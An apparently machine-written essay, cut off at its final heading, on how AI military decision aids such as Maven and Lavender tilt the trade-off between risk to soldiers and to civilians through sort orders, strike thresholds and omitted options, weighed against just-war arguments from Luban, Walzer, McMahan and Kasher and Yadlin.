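# How military AI decision aids should trade off the risk to soldiers and the risk to civilians

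## What choice between soldiers and civilians does a decision aid face?

A military decision aid is software that informs or recommends decisions that a person in an armed force still makes, such as where to look, whom to treat as an enemy, what to strike first and with which weapon, and which plan to follow. Armies have used computers to help with such decisions for decades, and more recently they have added systems that learn from data. Many of these decisions divide risk between soldiers and the civilians who live where they fight. An army that fires from a distance usually loses fewer of its own soldiers but kills more civilians than one that fights at close range.

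*Risk Taking and Force Protection*, by the legal philosopher David Luban (2011), reduces the problem to an army choosing how to fight in a city where enemy irregulars are scattered through civilian neighbourhoods. In what Luban calls Close Engagement, soldiers go house to house and must hold fire when innocent people are present, except in unmistakable self-defence. In Distant Engagement, the army uses artillery, aircraft or drones, which destroy whole buildings along with anyone in or near them. Luban stipulates that both methods would work but that the distant one discriminates less well between fighters and everyone else. The same choice arises at other scales, as in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, where flying low was the close option and flying high the distant one.

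In the ethics and law of war, a soldier is a member of a fighting force, and the other side may attack him. A civilian is anyone else, and attackers may not aim at civilians. Someone who takes up arms loses that protection, and Luban counts such a person as a fighter. He uses "enemy civilians" to mean civilians who belong to the other side's population, including infants and people who may detest their own government. Unintended harm, which armies call collateral damage, is harm to civilians that an attacker does not aim at but may well foresee, even with certainty.

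Under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of moral philosophy, an otherwise acceptable act that causes harm to civilians can be permissible under certain conditions if the harm is a side effect that the person foresees but does not intend. Proportionality limits this permission by forbidding attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Force protection, which is any measure that lowers the risk to an army's own soldiers, complicates this rule. If keeping soldiers alive counts as a military advantage, then the more weight it gets, the more civilian deaths the rule will allow. The law sets no numerical value for this weight, but Luban points out that unlimited weight would leave the rule with no purpose.

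It is hard to describe the choice without implying praise or blame. Saying that soldiers who pick the distant method shift risk onto civilians makes them sound cowardly, while saying that soldiers who pick the close method accept extra risk to spare civilians makes them sound heroic. But these are the only two ways to fight in the scenario, and it would be odd if every soldier had to be either a coward or a hero. Luban argues that each phrase assumes a normal amount of risk for a soldier to bear, and that this baseline is what people disagree about. He continues to use both phrases but asks the reader to ignore the praise and blame they imply.

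Whoever designs a screen for a commander runs into the same trap. Print "added risk to own force" beside the ground assault, and the air strike has become the normal case. Print "added civilian casualties" beside the air strike, and the ground assault has. A more neutral display would give all four quantities, since each tactic puts some risk on each group. (Luban compares the differences between them in what he calls the risk transfer ratio.)

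He also warns against considering only two ways of attacking, because doing so assumes a military necessity that may not exist. The army could instead withdraw or stay where it is, and a unit taking fire from a building can sometimes go round it.

### Risk-transfer war

Luban's army chooses between tactics in one city. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, the sociologist Martin Shaw (2004) argues that Western states had by then built the choice into their whole way of fighting. In what he calls risk-transfer war, bombing and long-range fire do most of the killing, mostly of enemy fighters, and local allies do as much of the ground combat as possible. Small massacres of civilians recur, and governments manage the news coverage of them. Governments are less troubled by indirect deaths, such as those caused by wrecked water supplies or flight from the fighting,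 because these are harder to count and to blame on anyone. On the estimates Shaw uses, enemy action killed no Western soldiers in Kosovo, while Western action directly killed about 500 civilians.

Shaw calls the transfer of risk to civilians "deliberate and systematic". He argues that planners know high-altitude bombing keeps aircrew safe but produces targeting errors, so when they choose it they also choose who will bear the danger. That is a fair inference about the risk, but it does not show that anyone wanted the deaths, and Shaw agrees that nobody specifically intended them. He also grants that this way of war kills far fewer civilians than the bombing of the Second World War or Vietnam did. His more damaging charge is that armies reduce civilian risk only as far as they must to avoid bad publicity. Casualty figures cannot settle this charge because it is about motives.

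Shaw's account is useful for designing a decision aid because of the number of groups it includes. Risk can move to partner forces as well as to civilians, and it can reach civilians months later and miles away. A calculation that counts only a military's own soldiers and the people near the blast would record the benefit of both transfers but miss the added risk to others.

### What decision aids put on the screen

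Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) survey the field in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* and sort these systems by function into those that describe, predict or recommend. They use the word "support" with reservations, because some of the systems seem to weaken the human role they are supposed to assist. Sorting the systems by output helps with the question of risk, though one product often has several kinds of output.

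The simplest output is a detection, in which software finds an object in an image and marks it. Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, does this with satellite and drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that potential targets appear in yellow boxes on the user's map. Maven is now widely used. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put its users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). By the end of November, Poland had also signed a contract for the system (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland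 picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

An identity estimate is a score for how likely a person is to be a fighter. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an early case, the US National Security Agency's Skynet, which reportedly mined Pakistani phone records and gave high scores to people whose travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. The best-known recent system is Lavender, which they list among those Israel reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional case built on techniques that, according to Airwars, advanced militaries use today. In it, software scores a man seven on a scale of one to ten, the system classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing army, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence.

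Casualty estimates concern the people around the target. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Palantir's Target Workbench supplies information for these estimates. AI flags civilians in the area, including people passing through, and a user confirms or rejects each detection. Confirmed detections can then be included in the check for collateral harm. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection had used Maven's rapid spread to advance a tool that would give field commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment, and that the Pentagon had sharply cut the centre's staff.

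Other systems rank targets. *AI-Powered Target Bank Warfare*, an article on the trade site Autonomy Global, reports that Maven suggests hundreds or thousands of targets and orders them by importance. CSIS documents a ranking of the aircraft and other weapons available for a given target. Either kind of ranking can shift risk between soldiers and civilians.

The most ambitious output is a course of action, meaning a whole plan or several to choose from. Thunderforge, which Scale AI is building for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, drafts operations plans, plays them out in automated wargames and compares their advantages, disadvantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One (2025) reported that, in spring 2025, staff at the US Indo-Pacific Command were about to try it in an exercise. By October 2026 it was in use across the Pacific and European commands, according to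 *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. The digest also repeats a finding that planning teams completed their analysis 36% faster with no loss of quality. The same figure appears in the title of a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

A newer system, Agent Network, continuously scans intelligence and offers commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the system does not itself select or strike targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) notes continuing concerns about how to govern such agents.

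### How software that mentions neither group still tilts the choice

CSIS reports that in public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a detected target and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. None of these measures harm to people. In Luban's city, to use invented figures, a jet (Distant Engagement) could hit the house in six minutes, while a platoon would need fifty to reach and clear it. A list sorted by time would put the jet first. This would happen even though nobody wrote a rule that ranks soldiers above civilians, because a score that omits civilian deaths produces the same order as one that gives them a weight of zero.

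The score leaves out soldiers' deaths as well, but sorting by speed protects soldiers as reliably as an explicit preference would, because the fast option here is also the one that is safe for them. Sorting by the cost of munitions might put the platoon first and favor civilians instead. CSIS notes that Maven shows the locations of friendly forces and civilian populations in the same interface, so a commander can look at them. The demonstrations CSIS describes don't show whether those locations affect the order of the list.

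When a decision aid estimates whether a person is a fighter, its strike threshold sets the trade-off between the risk to soldiers and the risk to civilians. The threshold is the probability of hostility above which the aid recommends an attack. Let $p$ be the probability that the person is a fighter, $c$ the badness of killing a civilian, and $f$ the badness of leaving a fighter alone. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire when $(1-p)c < pf$, or equivalently when $p > c/(c+f)$. A threshold of 0.7 therefore fits the view that killing a civilian by mistake is 7/3 (about 2.3) times as bad as leaving a fighter alone.

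A threshold of 0.7 can weigh a soldier's death more heavily than a civilian's, even though it sounds protective of civilians, because a fighter left alone does not always kill a soldier. Suppose he would do so one time in ten, and that protecting soldiers is the only reason to shoot him. Then $f$ is a tenth of a soldier's death, and the threshold implies that one soldier's death is as bad as a little over four civilian deaths. If there are other reasons to shoot him, that number falls. The calculation also assumes that a score of seven out of ten means a probability of 0.7, which is only justified if someone has checked the scores against the facts. An engineer could choose 0.7 because it gave a manageable number of alerts, and never learn how it weighed soldiers' deaths against civilians'.

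Designers influence the choice between soldiers and civilians when they decide what to train the software to detect. CNA, a US research organisation, observes that forces can fixate on a target and miss civilians passing through, and it proposes software that watches for them and sends an alert. Without such software, a detector built to find launchers and trucks will map only those, and a street that looks empty on the map may have civilians in it. The records that software could learn from are also uneven. Shaw notes that defence ministries publish the names of their own dead, so anyone can count Western military losses quite precisely, while figures for everyone else are estimates. Just Security finds no one in the US defence department who appears to have the job of steering AI investment towards protecting civilians, so it's not obvious who would fill these gaps.

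A course-of-action tool can bias the choice by leaving out options. If it generates five ways to attack the house but doesn't include going around it, it builds in the assumption that Luban warned against, and no weighting of the five plans can correct for the missing option.

One fair objection is that good software might remove the need to choose between soldiers and civilians. In 2011 Luban assumed that distant fire distinguishes fighters from civilians less well than soldiers at the door do, and he set aside drones good enough to reverse this as science fiction. If sensors can now tell from a distance who is in a building, distant fire could become safer for both soldiers and civilians. This must be partly right, and it is a good reason to want better detection. But better detection doesn't help when fighters and a family are in the same house. An army can also use up the gain by striking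 more houses at the same error rate, which leaves civilians no safer in total.

The other objection is that a person still decides and can ignore the list. That is true of any decision aid, but it matters how much of the decision is left when the person sees the list. Luban prefers to put his question to the officer at headquarters who writes the rules of engagement, because that officer has time to reflect and, unlike a soldier under fire, has no personal reason to prefer the soldier's life. Whoever sets a default sort order or a threshold is even further from the fighting. That person settles part of the trade-off months ahead, perhaps without realizing it, and the commander who receives the list may have three minutes to notice that this has happened.

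## Must soldiers accept risk to spare civilians?

Whoever sets a decision aid's defaults can look for guidance to the just war tradition, a long line of religious and secular thought about when and how people may fight. It mostly holds that soldiers must accept some extra danger to spare civilians. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, uses "the priority of combatants" for the opposing view that soldiers may put their own safety before that of enemy or neutral civilians. He thinks this view is plainly false for anyone fighting for an unjust cause, so he considers only soldiers whose war is just, and he thinks it is false for them too.

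### Frank Richards and the cellars

The doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths only if the soldier does not intend them, as a goal or a means. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks this condition is too easy to meet, because soldiers in battle are nearly always thinking about the enemy and can nearly always say truthfully that they did not intend to kill civilians. Luban illustrates the problem by imagining a soldier who avoids committing a war crime by concentrating on the enemy while doing exactly what he had already planned to do.

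Walzer finds a better model in the First World War memoir of Frank Richards, an enlisted British soldier. Richards's unit was clearing a French village with grenades. The safe way to clear a cellar was to throw in a grenade before looking inside, but some cellars had civilians in them, so the men shouted down first. At one cellar, Richards and another man shouted twice and heard nothing. They were about to pull the pins when a young woman cried out and came up the steps. She and her family had been there for days and had been too frightened to answer. Richards wrote that if she had kept quiet, "we would have innocently murdered them all".

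Walzer takes Richards's word "innocently" seriously. On his reading, the men would have been innocent because they had shouted a warning, and Richards would have called the killings murder if they had not. Yet the doctrine of double effect would have let Richards throw bombs without warning. Enemy soldiers were using many of the cellars, civilian deaths would not have served his purpose, and routinely throwing first would have kept soldiers safer and helped them take the village sooner. Walzer therefore adds a second intention to the doctrine. A soldier must aim at the target and also try to reduce the civilian harm he foresees, "accepting costs to himself".

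The story is good evidence of what a decent soldier felt he had to do. It is weaker evidence of how much danger he had to accept, because we don't know how likely it was that Germans would come up the steps firing. Luban thinks that if shouting gave Richards an even chance of death or injury, it was heroic and beyond his duty. Walzer told Luban privately that he had assumed the risk was minimal. The case therefore supports a duty to take small risks, but a duty to take large ones needs further argument.

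Walzer thinks proportionality is not enough. He uses a British journalist's account of how American troops fought in Korea, though he does not vouch for its fairness. A battalion on the road to Pyongyang came under fire from a hillside. Tanks and fighter planes attacked the hill with shells and rockets but missed the machine gunners, and a platoon began moving towards them after more than an hour. The journalist wrote that this way of fighting killed large numbers of civilians. Walzer argues that the officers should have sent a patrol before using the big guns, even if the civilian deaths were proportionate to what the bombardment achieved. He wants officers to value their soldiers' lives, but thinks they may not save them by killing innocent people.

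This makes the duty to accept risk separate from proportionality, as McMahan agrees. He imagines an attack that aims only at fighters and does far more good than harm, but kills two civilians. Another attack, just as likely to succeed, would spare the civilians, but four of the attacking soldiers would die. He thinks just war theory needs a new principle for distributing harm between soldiers and civilians, because the traditional ones don't settle which attack to choose. A decision aid that checked each plan only for proportionality could likewise pass both the bombardment and the patrol, giving a commander no reason to prefer either.

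### Margalit and Walzer's reasons

In 2009, after Israel's invasion of Gaza, Walzer returned to the question in an essay for The New York Review of Books, written with the philosopher Avishai Margalit. They were responding to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who had ranked the safety of an army's own soldiers above that of enemy civilians outside its control. Margalit and Walzer rejected this ranking, citing soldiers' capacity to injure, their role, and the value of limiting the scope of war. McMahan shares their conclusion but thinks it deserves better arguments.

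Margalit and Walzer hold that the capacity to injure people makes combatants legitimate targets, and that civilians are not legitimate targets because they lack it. McMahan replies that outside war, being able to injure people doesn't make someone a legitimate target. If a policewoman draws her gun to stop a murderer, he doesn't gain a right to shoot her in self-defence. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, makes the same point about the Allied soldiers who landed in Normandy. It is hard to see how they could have lost their right to life by threatening men who were defending genocide and conquest.

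Even if this reason survived the objection, it would be a mistake to rest the duty on it. It would explain whom an army may aim at, but Richards's grenade raises the question of who should bear harm that nobody aims at.

The argument from limiting war starts from the idea that violence is evil and that people should contain it as far as they realistically can. Margalit and Walzer say the line between combatants and noncombatants is the only morally relevant one that all sides can agree on, so holding to it keeps part of human life out of the war. McMahan objects that the main purpose of a just war is to stop wrongdoers from violating the rights of innocent people, rather than to reduce violence, and that this can take more violence than surrendering would. He argues that most aggressors use violence only to get land, wealth or power, so their victims could usually minimize violence by surrendering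 at once, which Margalit and Walzer don't recommend.

He adds that Margalit and Walzer's view may make unjust wars easier to start. They hold that soldiers on the unjust side do no wrong as long as they fight by the rules. A soldier who believes this loses a strong reason to refuse to fight, so a government planning an unjust war has less to fear from refusals.

McMahan's objection works against the claim that individual soldiers have duties to civilians because those duties limit violence, but it is weaker against adopting a rule for that reason. He believes some civilians can be morally liable to harm, but he still wants the law to ban every intentional attack on civilians, because nearly everyone who fights believes his own side is in the right and would abuse an exception. A decision aid's settings resemble law in this respect, because thousands of people may use them, most of them sure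 of their cause. Whoever chooses the settings therefore has reason to consider what happens when everyone follows them.

### The soldier's job

Margalit and Walzer say that a soldier takes on a risk by wearing a uniform and should not shift it to people without his training. McMahan thinks they are essentially right about the soldier's role, but that the training is irrelevant, since a soldier sent into battle untrained would have the same duty. In his view, soldiers must take the risk because they have pledged to do that job and are paid for it, as police officers, firefighters and lifeguards are.

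McMahan tests this on a case in which a gang is beating an innocent person. A police officer can stop the attack in a way that is safe for her but injures the victim, though much less badly than the gang would. Or she can stop it in a way that spares the victim but injures her, less badly than the safe method would injure the victim. McMahan thinks the officer should take the injury herself. But a passer-by who differed from the officer only in not having her job could choose the safe method, and the victim would have no justified complaint.

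Luban also derives soldiers' duty to accept risk from their profession, but he bases it on honour, while McMahan bases it on a pledge. He thinks firefighters go into burning buildings because honourable firefighters do so, and that their contract with the fire department has little to do with it. In 2009 he asked ethics teachers at the US military academy at West Point about "going in heavy", or answering fire with air strikes to keep soldiers safe. Three majors who had fought in Iraq and a colonel replied, and all four thought soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. One major wrote that the moral basis of soldiering is the protection of the innocent, and that a soldier must not treat his own life as more valuable than a civilian's. Luban admits that four career officers who teach ethics are not a representative sample.

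Unlike fire brigades, armies exist to win wars rather than to rescue people. McMahan's partial answer is that firefighters must also take risks to avoid hurting people in the course of their work, and soldiers share this part of the job. But the argument still depends on what the job is. An army could tell its recruits that their safety will come before that of foreign civilians, and they would then have pledged something different. Codes of honour can also change. Soldiers would probably still have a duty to accept some risk to spare civilians after such a change, and if so, the duty must have another source as well.

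### Conscripts

The argument that soldiers must accept risk because it is part of their job is also harder to apply to soldiers who did not choose that job. In a September 2009 debate with Margalit and Walzer, the historian Shmuel Galai wrote that death and injury are occupational risks for professionals, but that the Israeli army consists mostly of conscripts, joined by reservists in wartime, and so of "civilians bearing arms". Margalit and Walzer accepted this as an explanation of why Israelis are so sensitive to casualties, but rejected it as a moral claim, arguing that an army is an army whoever serves in it. Walzer had argued much the same in 1977 about the Americans who never chose to fight in Korea, writing that soldiers' special rights in war come with obligations.

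This answer doesn't explain why a conscript should owe what a volunteer promised. McMahan argues that if a country needs an army and conscription is the fairest way to raise one, people may have a moral duty to serve when called, and that anyone with a duty to take the job also has the duties that go with it. He is unsure about people who enlist because poverty leaves them almost no other option. He concedes that the argument from the job fails when conscription is unjust and the conscript had no duty to join.

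McMahan thinks such cases are rare, because the war would have to be just, the conscription unjust and the conscript free of any duty to enlist. When a just war is short of soldiers, fit people usually have a duty to enlist. The requirement that the war be just also excludes many conscripts, since many governments have forced people to fight in unjust wars. On his view, those conscripts have no right to endanger civilians in the first place, so their reluctance can't give them permission to endanger more.

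### Killing and letting die

McMahan's other main argument applies to conscripts and volunteers alike. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die, other things being equal. They allow some self-preference, so a person may save herself or her child instead of two strangers. But they don't usually allow her to kill even one innocent bystander to save herself, even as a side effect. A soldier who orders an air strike on an occupied house to avoid storming it kills the people inside. If he holds back and the enemy shoots him, he has allowed his own death. McMahan concludes that he must not kill an innocent person to prevent it.

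People often blur the distinction between killing civilians and letting them die by asking whether soldiers must take risks to "protect" enemy civilians. In a letter of August 2009, the political scientist Shlomo Avineri wrote that no elected leader would put soldiers in the same danger to defend enemy civilians as to defend his own civilians. Margalit and Walzer replied that a state has to protect foreign civilians only when it is attacking. The United States doesn't owe Afghans police protection or health care, but it must take care not to harm them when it bombs near their homes. McMahan points out that Margalit and Walzer had invited the confusion by writing about risks taken to "save" civilians. A planning tool can blur the same distinction by adding up all expected civilian deaths under each plan, whoever causes them. If killing is worse than letting die, the tool should list the deaths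 caused by the army's own fire separately.

The distinction is easiest to apply when the deaths are certain, as they are in most of McMahan's examples. A real choice might be between a small chance of killing a family and a large chance of losing a squad. The claim that killing is worse can't settle that choice on its own, because it doesn't specify how much worse.

McMahan also admits to an intuition he can't explain. If a parent can save her child only in a way that unavoidably kills a bystander, doing so seems to him more than merely excusable. He sets the case aside because soldiers are rarely so close to the civilians they defend, but they may be that close to one another. Luban reports that US military medical officers, asked whether to use their only kit on a wounded American or another wounded soldier, overwhelmingly chose the American "because he's our brother". Luban replies that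 such loyalty can't determine what soldiers owe civilians, since an army could then reduce its duties to civilians by drilling its soldiers to put comrades first. That seems right, and it is a reason to be careful with the parent's case too.

On McMahan's account, some civilians have a weaker claim to be spared than others. Suppose a government is holding a hundred innocent people and will kill fifty of them at random. An intervening army can stop this with an attack that will kill five of the hundred. The attack raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, and McMahan thinks it is fair for people who stand to gain to share the danger of their own rescue. But the soldiers may not shift all of the danger to the prisoners, because the duties of their job and the wrong of killing still count against doing so. McMahan argues that NATO could fairly have shifted some of the risk in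 Kosovo to the Kosovar Albanians it was defending, but that it shifted nearly all of it. Bystanders who gain nothing from the fighting have the strongest claim to be spared, so a single estimate of "civilian casualties" can combine people to whom soldiers owe different amounts of care.

He allows one more exception, when an army must preserve its soldiers to win and so prevent more wrongful killing later. But this reason would apply equally to the army's own civilians, so anyone who uses it against enemy civilians should hesitate.

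### Danger of one's own making

Luban gives most weight to the fact that soldiers create the danger. In ordinary life people don't have to take risks whenever doing so would make others safer. Someone who buys a huge car for protection in a crash makes the roads more dangerous for people in small ones, but few would say she has wronged them. Luban thinks soldiers are more like people who blast rock or ship dangerous chemicals. If something goes wrong, it is wrong for the person in charge to run away and leave bystanders to suffer when she could take a risk to control it, even if the accident was not her fault. He cites *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a judge said that someone who damages another while managing his own affairs, however innocently, should be the one to suffer. Luban grants that the comparison is imperfect, since the case was about who should pay for damage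 and his question is who should run the risk.

Walzer had applied the same idea in 1977 to the sinking of the liner *Laconia* during the Second World War. A German submarine sank the ship without knowing who was aboard, leaving British servicemen, their families and 1,800 Italian prisoners in the water. Admiral Doenitz ordered a rescue, but after Allied planes attacked the submarines he restricted it to the Italians. Walzer argues that the crews could break off the rescue during an attack but could not abandon it merely because another attack might come. They had put the civilians in danger, he says, so they owed them help at some risk to themselves. In October 2009 Yaari, Margalit and Walzer agreed more generally that an army that puts civilians in danger must minimise that danger, whoever the civilians are.

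An army might answer that the enemy created the danger by hiding among civilians. The colonel who replied to Luban said he didn't think anyone had worked out what soldiers should do when the enemy exploits the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, accepts that terrorists who hide among civilians bear the primary responsibility for the resulting harm, but not all of it, because the soldiers still choose how to attack. This is a good reply as far as it goes, since two parties can both be responsible for a danger, and the misconduct of one doesn't cancel the other's duties to the civilians caught between them.

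Unwilling conscripts are a bigger problem for Luban's argument than they may seem. Luban quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought the loss should fall on the party whose "voluntary conduct" caused it, and a man fighting under threat of prison has little choice. In his case, the argument implies that the loss should fall on the government that sent him and the officers who chose the tactic. They can't take the risk in his place, but they can choose another way of attacking or call off the attack.

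A soldier's equipment matters whether or not he volunteered. Luban notes that modern soldiers have armour, training, comrades and medical care, so they can survive dangers that civilians can't. Lazar argues that deliberate attacks on innocent civilians are worse than attacks on innocent soldiers because we have special duties to protect vulnerable people and because killing the defenceless adds a further wrong. Applying this argument to unintended deaths takes an extra step, but the step seems reasonable, since civilians are just as defenceless when soldiers don't intend to kill them.

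### May people who have never fought judge soldiers?

Luban never served in an army, and he raises this as an objection to his own argument. Paul Fussell, a writer and former infantryman, makes the angriest version of this objection in his essay "Thank God for the Atom Bomb". He dismissed *The Warriors*, J. Glenn Gray's respected book on the morality of soldiering, because Gray had spent the war as an interrogator at division headquarters, miles behind the fighting. By this standard, even most people in uniform know too little about combat to judge it.

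Luban replies that civilians also have something at stake. When soldiers take less risk, civilians lose homes, limbs and relatives, and they could say just as fairly that nobody who hasn't lived in a battle zone may judge. He agrees that outsiders should defer to soldiers on what is reasonable in a firefight. But he argues that a claim about civilians' rights doesn't rest only on the experience of the people who endanger them, and that all moral judgement depends on being able to imagine someone else's situation. He adds that if combat were beyond morality, no society would be entitled to send soldiers into it.

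The last point seems to me a decisive reason not to bar outsiders altogether. It still leaves soldiers a large say, because Luban thinks combat experience matters in deciding how much extra risk they must bear. Like philosophers, engineers who build decision aids can reason about what civilians are owed, but they need soldiers to tell them what a house search is like.

### "Some risk"

In 1977 Walzer said that civilians have a right to "due care", which he compared to the care a gas company owes to people whose street it digs up. The company must follow strict safety standards, but it may relax them if an explosion is imminent in the next street. As a rough limit, he suggested that soldiers need not accept more risk if it would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

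That limit can be very demanding. In 1943 British and Norwegian officials wanted to destroy a heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway because German scientists needed the heavy water for work on an atomic bomb. They sent commandos instead of bombers because a raid was less likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American planes bombed the plant and killed twenty-two Norwegian civilians. Walzer thinks the officials were right to send commandos first and that the later bombing was justified. More people died in the failed raid than in the bombing, though the planners could not have known that would happen.

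By 2016 Walzer was asking for less precision. He wrote that "some risk" is the best guidance philosophers can give, and that it would be presumptuous to offer more from their offices. In his view, an officer should ask whether another way of carrying out the mission would hurt fewer civilians, and then whether the added danger to his own men falls within an acceptable range. Walzer doesn't say where that range begins or ends. He argues that Kasher and Yadlin need such a range too, because proportionality, which they accept, will sometimes rule out the attack that is safest for soldiers.

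This is sensible advice for an officer who can look at the house and talk to the platoon, but it is less useful to someone who is choosing a default months earlier and has to decide where the range ends. Walzer's "some risk" rules out a planning tool that always puts the safest option for soldiers first. But one tool might be set to accept an extra soldier's death to spare two civilians, and another only to spare two hundred. Both settings would expose soldiers to some risk, and Walzer's phrase gives no reason to prefer either.

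## May an army put its own soldiers before enemy civilians?

In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) object that "some risk" is too vague a standard for the soldiers who would have to take that risk. An army fighting in a city has to coordinate many people, and if each commander interpreted the phrase for himself, a soldier's danger would depend on which officer he served under. Kasher and Yadlin think the state owes the soldier one clear rule and a reason for it. Their own rule is that, in places the state doesn't control, soldiers should not take extra risks solely to spare foreign civilians.

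Asa Kasher is a philosopher who advised the Israeli army's College of National Defense, and Amos Yadlin is a major general who once commanded the college. In two papers in 2005, they set out their doctrine for a democratic state fighting terrorists who live and operate among other people. McMahan reports that many people, especially in Israel, believe the doctrine influenced how the army fought in Gaza in 2008–2009.

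### The soldier's question

Kasher and Yadlin describe a soldier as a citizen in uniform. A democratic state's highest duty is to protect its citizens' lives, and a citizen keeps his claim to that protection when he joins the army. The state may send him into danger only for overwhelming reasons, and it must be able to give him those reasons if he asks.

Defending fellow citizens from attack justifies the danger in most of what a soldier does. But suppose a shell would kill a terrorist, and a commander instead orders the soldier into the building only to spare the terrorist's neighbours. That order adds to the ordinary danger of fighting. The added danger needs its own justification, and Kasher and Yadlin believe nobody has given one.

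They support this view of war by comparing two countries. Both use lawful weapons, aim only at military targets and treat prisoners properly. One is a democracy whose soldiers can ask why the state is risking their lives and usually get an answer, while the other is a dictatorship that uses its soldiers as cannon fodder. Judged only by how they treat the enemy, the two armies would be morally equal, which is absurd. This is a good argument that an army can wrong its own soldiers and that a decision aid should count their deaths, but it doesn't show that the army may meet its obligations to them by putting other people's lives at risk instead.

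Walzer had spoken to soldiers who took pride in accepting risk for the sake of civilians and called it part of their work. Kasher and Yadlin reply that praising soldiers for going beyond their duty doesn't establish what that duty is, and that soldiers can be wrong about what their job requires. Even volunteering doesn't settle the matter, they argue, since a state could not justify slavery by finding people willing to be slaves. In Israel, the ordinary soldiers are conscripts. Kasher and Yadlin also count a man who asked to join the paratroopers as a conscript, because he could choose between units but could not choose to stay at home.

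They also do not accept Walzer's picture of well-protected soldiers and helpless civilians. They point out that the enemy aims at the soldiers, while usually nobody aims at the civilians nearby, and that soldiers run into mines and booby-trapped tunnels that a family in a basement does not. They add that civilians can leave when the army warns them, but this is the weakest of these claims. In a June 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Margalit and Walzer recalled that American forces in Vietnam had warned people to leave "free fire zones" and that some never left because they were old or sick, were looking after someone who was, feared looters, or had nowhere to go.

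Kasher and Yadlin also ask why Walzer thinks a soldier's life is worth less than that of a neighbour who may have chosen to shelter the terrorist. McMahan answers that nobody thinks this. The usual reasons for asking soldiers to take the risk concern their job and the wrong of killing, not the worth of their lives. He adds that if soldiers' and civilians' lives are equally precious, their worth alone can't justify putting the soldier first.

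### Effective control

Kasher and Yadlin argue that a state's responsibility for the people in a place depends on effective control, which it has when it has established authority there and can enforce it. A state that controls a district is responsible for everyone living in it, citizen or foreigner. Where it has no control, they argue, it isn't responsible for the fact that terrorists and bystanders live side by side, and endangering soldiers to separate them would mean taking on that responsibility "for no reason at all".

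This gives them an order of priorities. The army should try hardest to spare the people at the top:

1. its own citizens who are not fighting
2. uninvolved outsiders in places the state controls
3. its own soldiers
4. uninvolved outsiders in places the state does not control
5. outsiders who are indirectly involved in terrorism
6. outsiders who are directly involved, whom it may injure as far as it has to

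The order applies only if the state did not itself cause terrorists and bystanders to be mixed together, and a foreign power is responsible for the mixing.

In their June 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin complained that critics had misstated their view, and denied that they put the safety of "our" soldiers before that of "their" civilians. They are partly right, because their ranking puts a foreigner in a district the state controls above the state's own soldiers. But enemy civilians mostly live in places the attacking army doesn't control, and the critics' summary is accurate for them.

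Kasher and Yadlin object more convincingly to the slogan "zero risk", which they say critics invented. Ground combat always carries risk, so they prefer to ask whether a risk is justified or excessive. Even when an attack is proportionate, they want the army to try to spare bystanders by giving warnings, using precise weapons and delaying a strike when waiting makes sense. They mention more than 150,000 phone calls to residents during the Gaza operation. Kasher (2009), in *Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War*, adds that a state may not kill a harmless person to deter others, because people are not tools.

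They even claim to follow Walzer's own version of double effect, in which the soldier accepts "costs to himself", though they think these costs need not include danger. Margalit and Walzer replied that battles aren't like this, because an army that has telephoned a warning still has to find out whether people have left, and finding out will probably put soldiers at risk.

Kasher and Yadlin illustrate the doctrine with the example of a terrorist hiding in a building with civilians inside. The army could bomb the building, send infantry in to get the civilians out first, or use an armoured tractor to start knocking down the walls so that the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. They choose the tractor because it spares the civilians and its crew is in no more danger than anyone else in a war zone. They reject sending in infantry because that would expose soldiers to a high additional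 risk, and make success less likely, solely to reduce harm to civilians.

So their view doesn't always favour the bomb, and a planning tool that offered only the bomb and the infantry would have left out the tractor, the option they prefer. But with the tractor available, they also avoid the hard choice. They have already ruled out the infantry, so without the tractor the army may bomb if the bombing is proportionate, and they count lower risk to soldiers as part of the advantage that makes it proportionate.

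A footnote describes a case closer to that choice. Terrorists in a building in Gaza are about to fire a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot, and soldiers on foot would arrive too late. If the army sends them anyway, about twenty residents and ten soldiers could die. If it bombs the building, a few of the terrorists' neighbours could die. Because twenty townspeople are also at risk, many people who oppose putting soldiers first would still choose to bomb, so the case doesn't test whether soldiers come first.

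### Four groups of hostages

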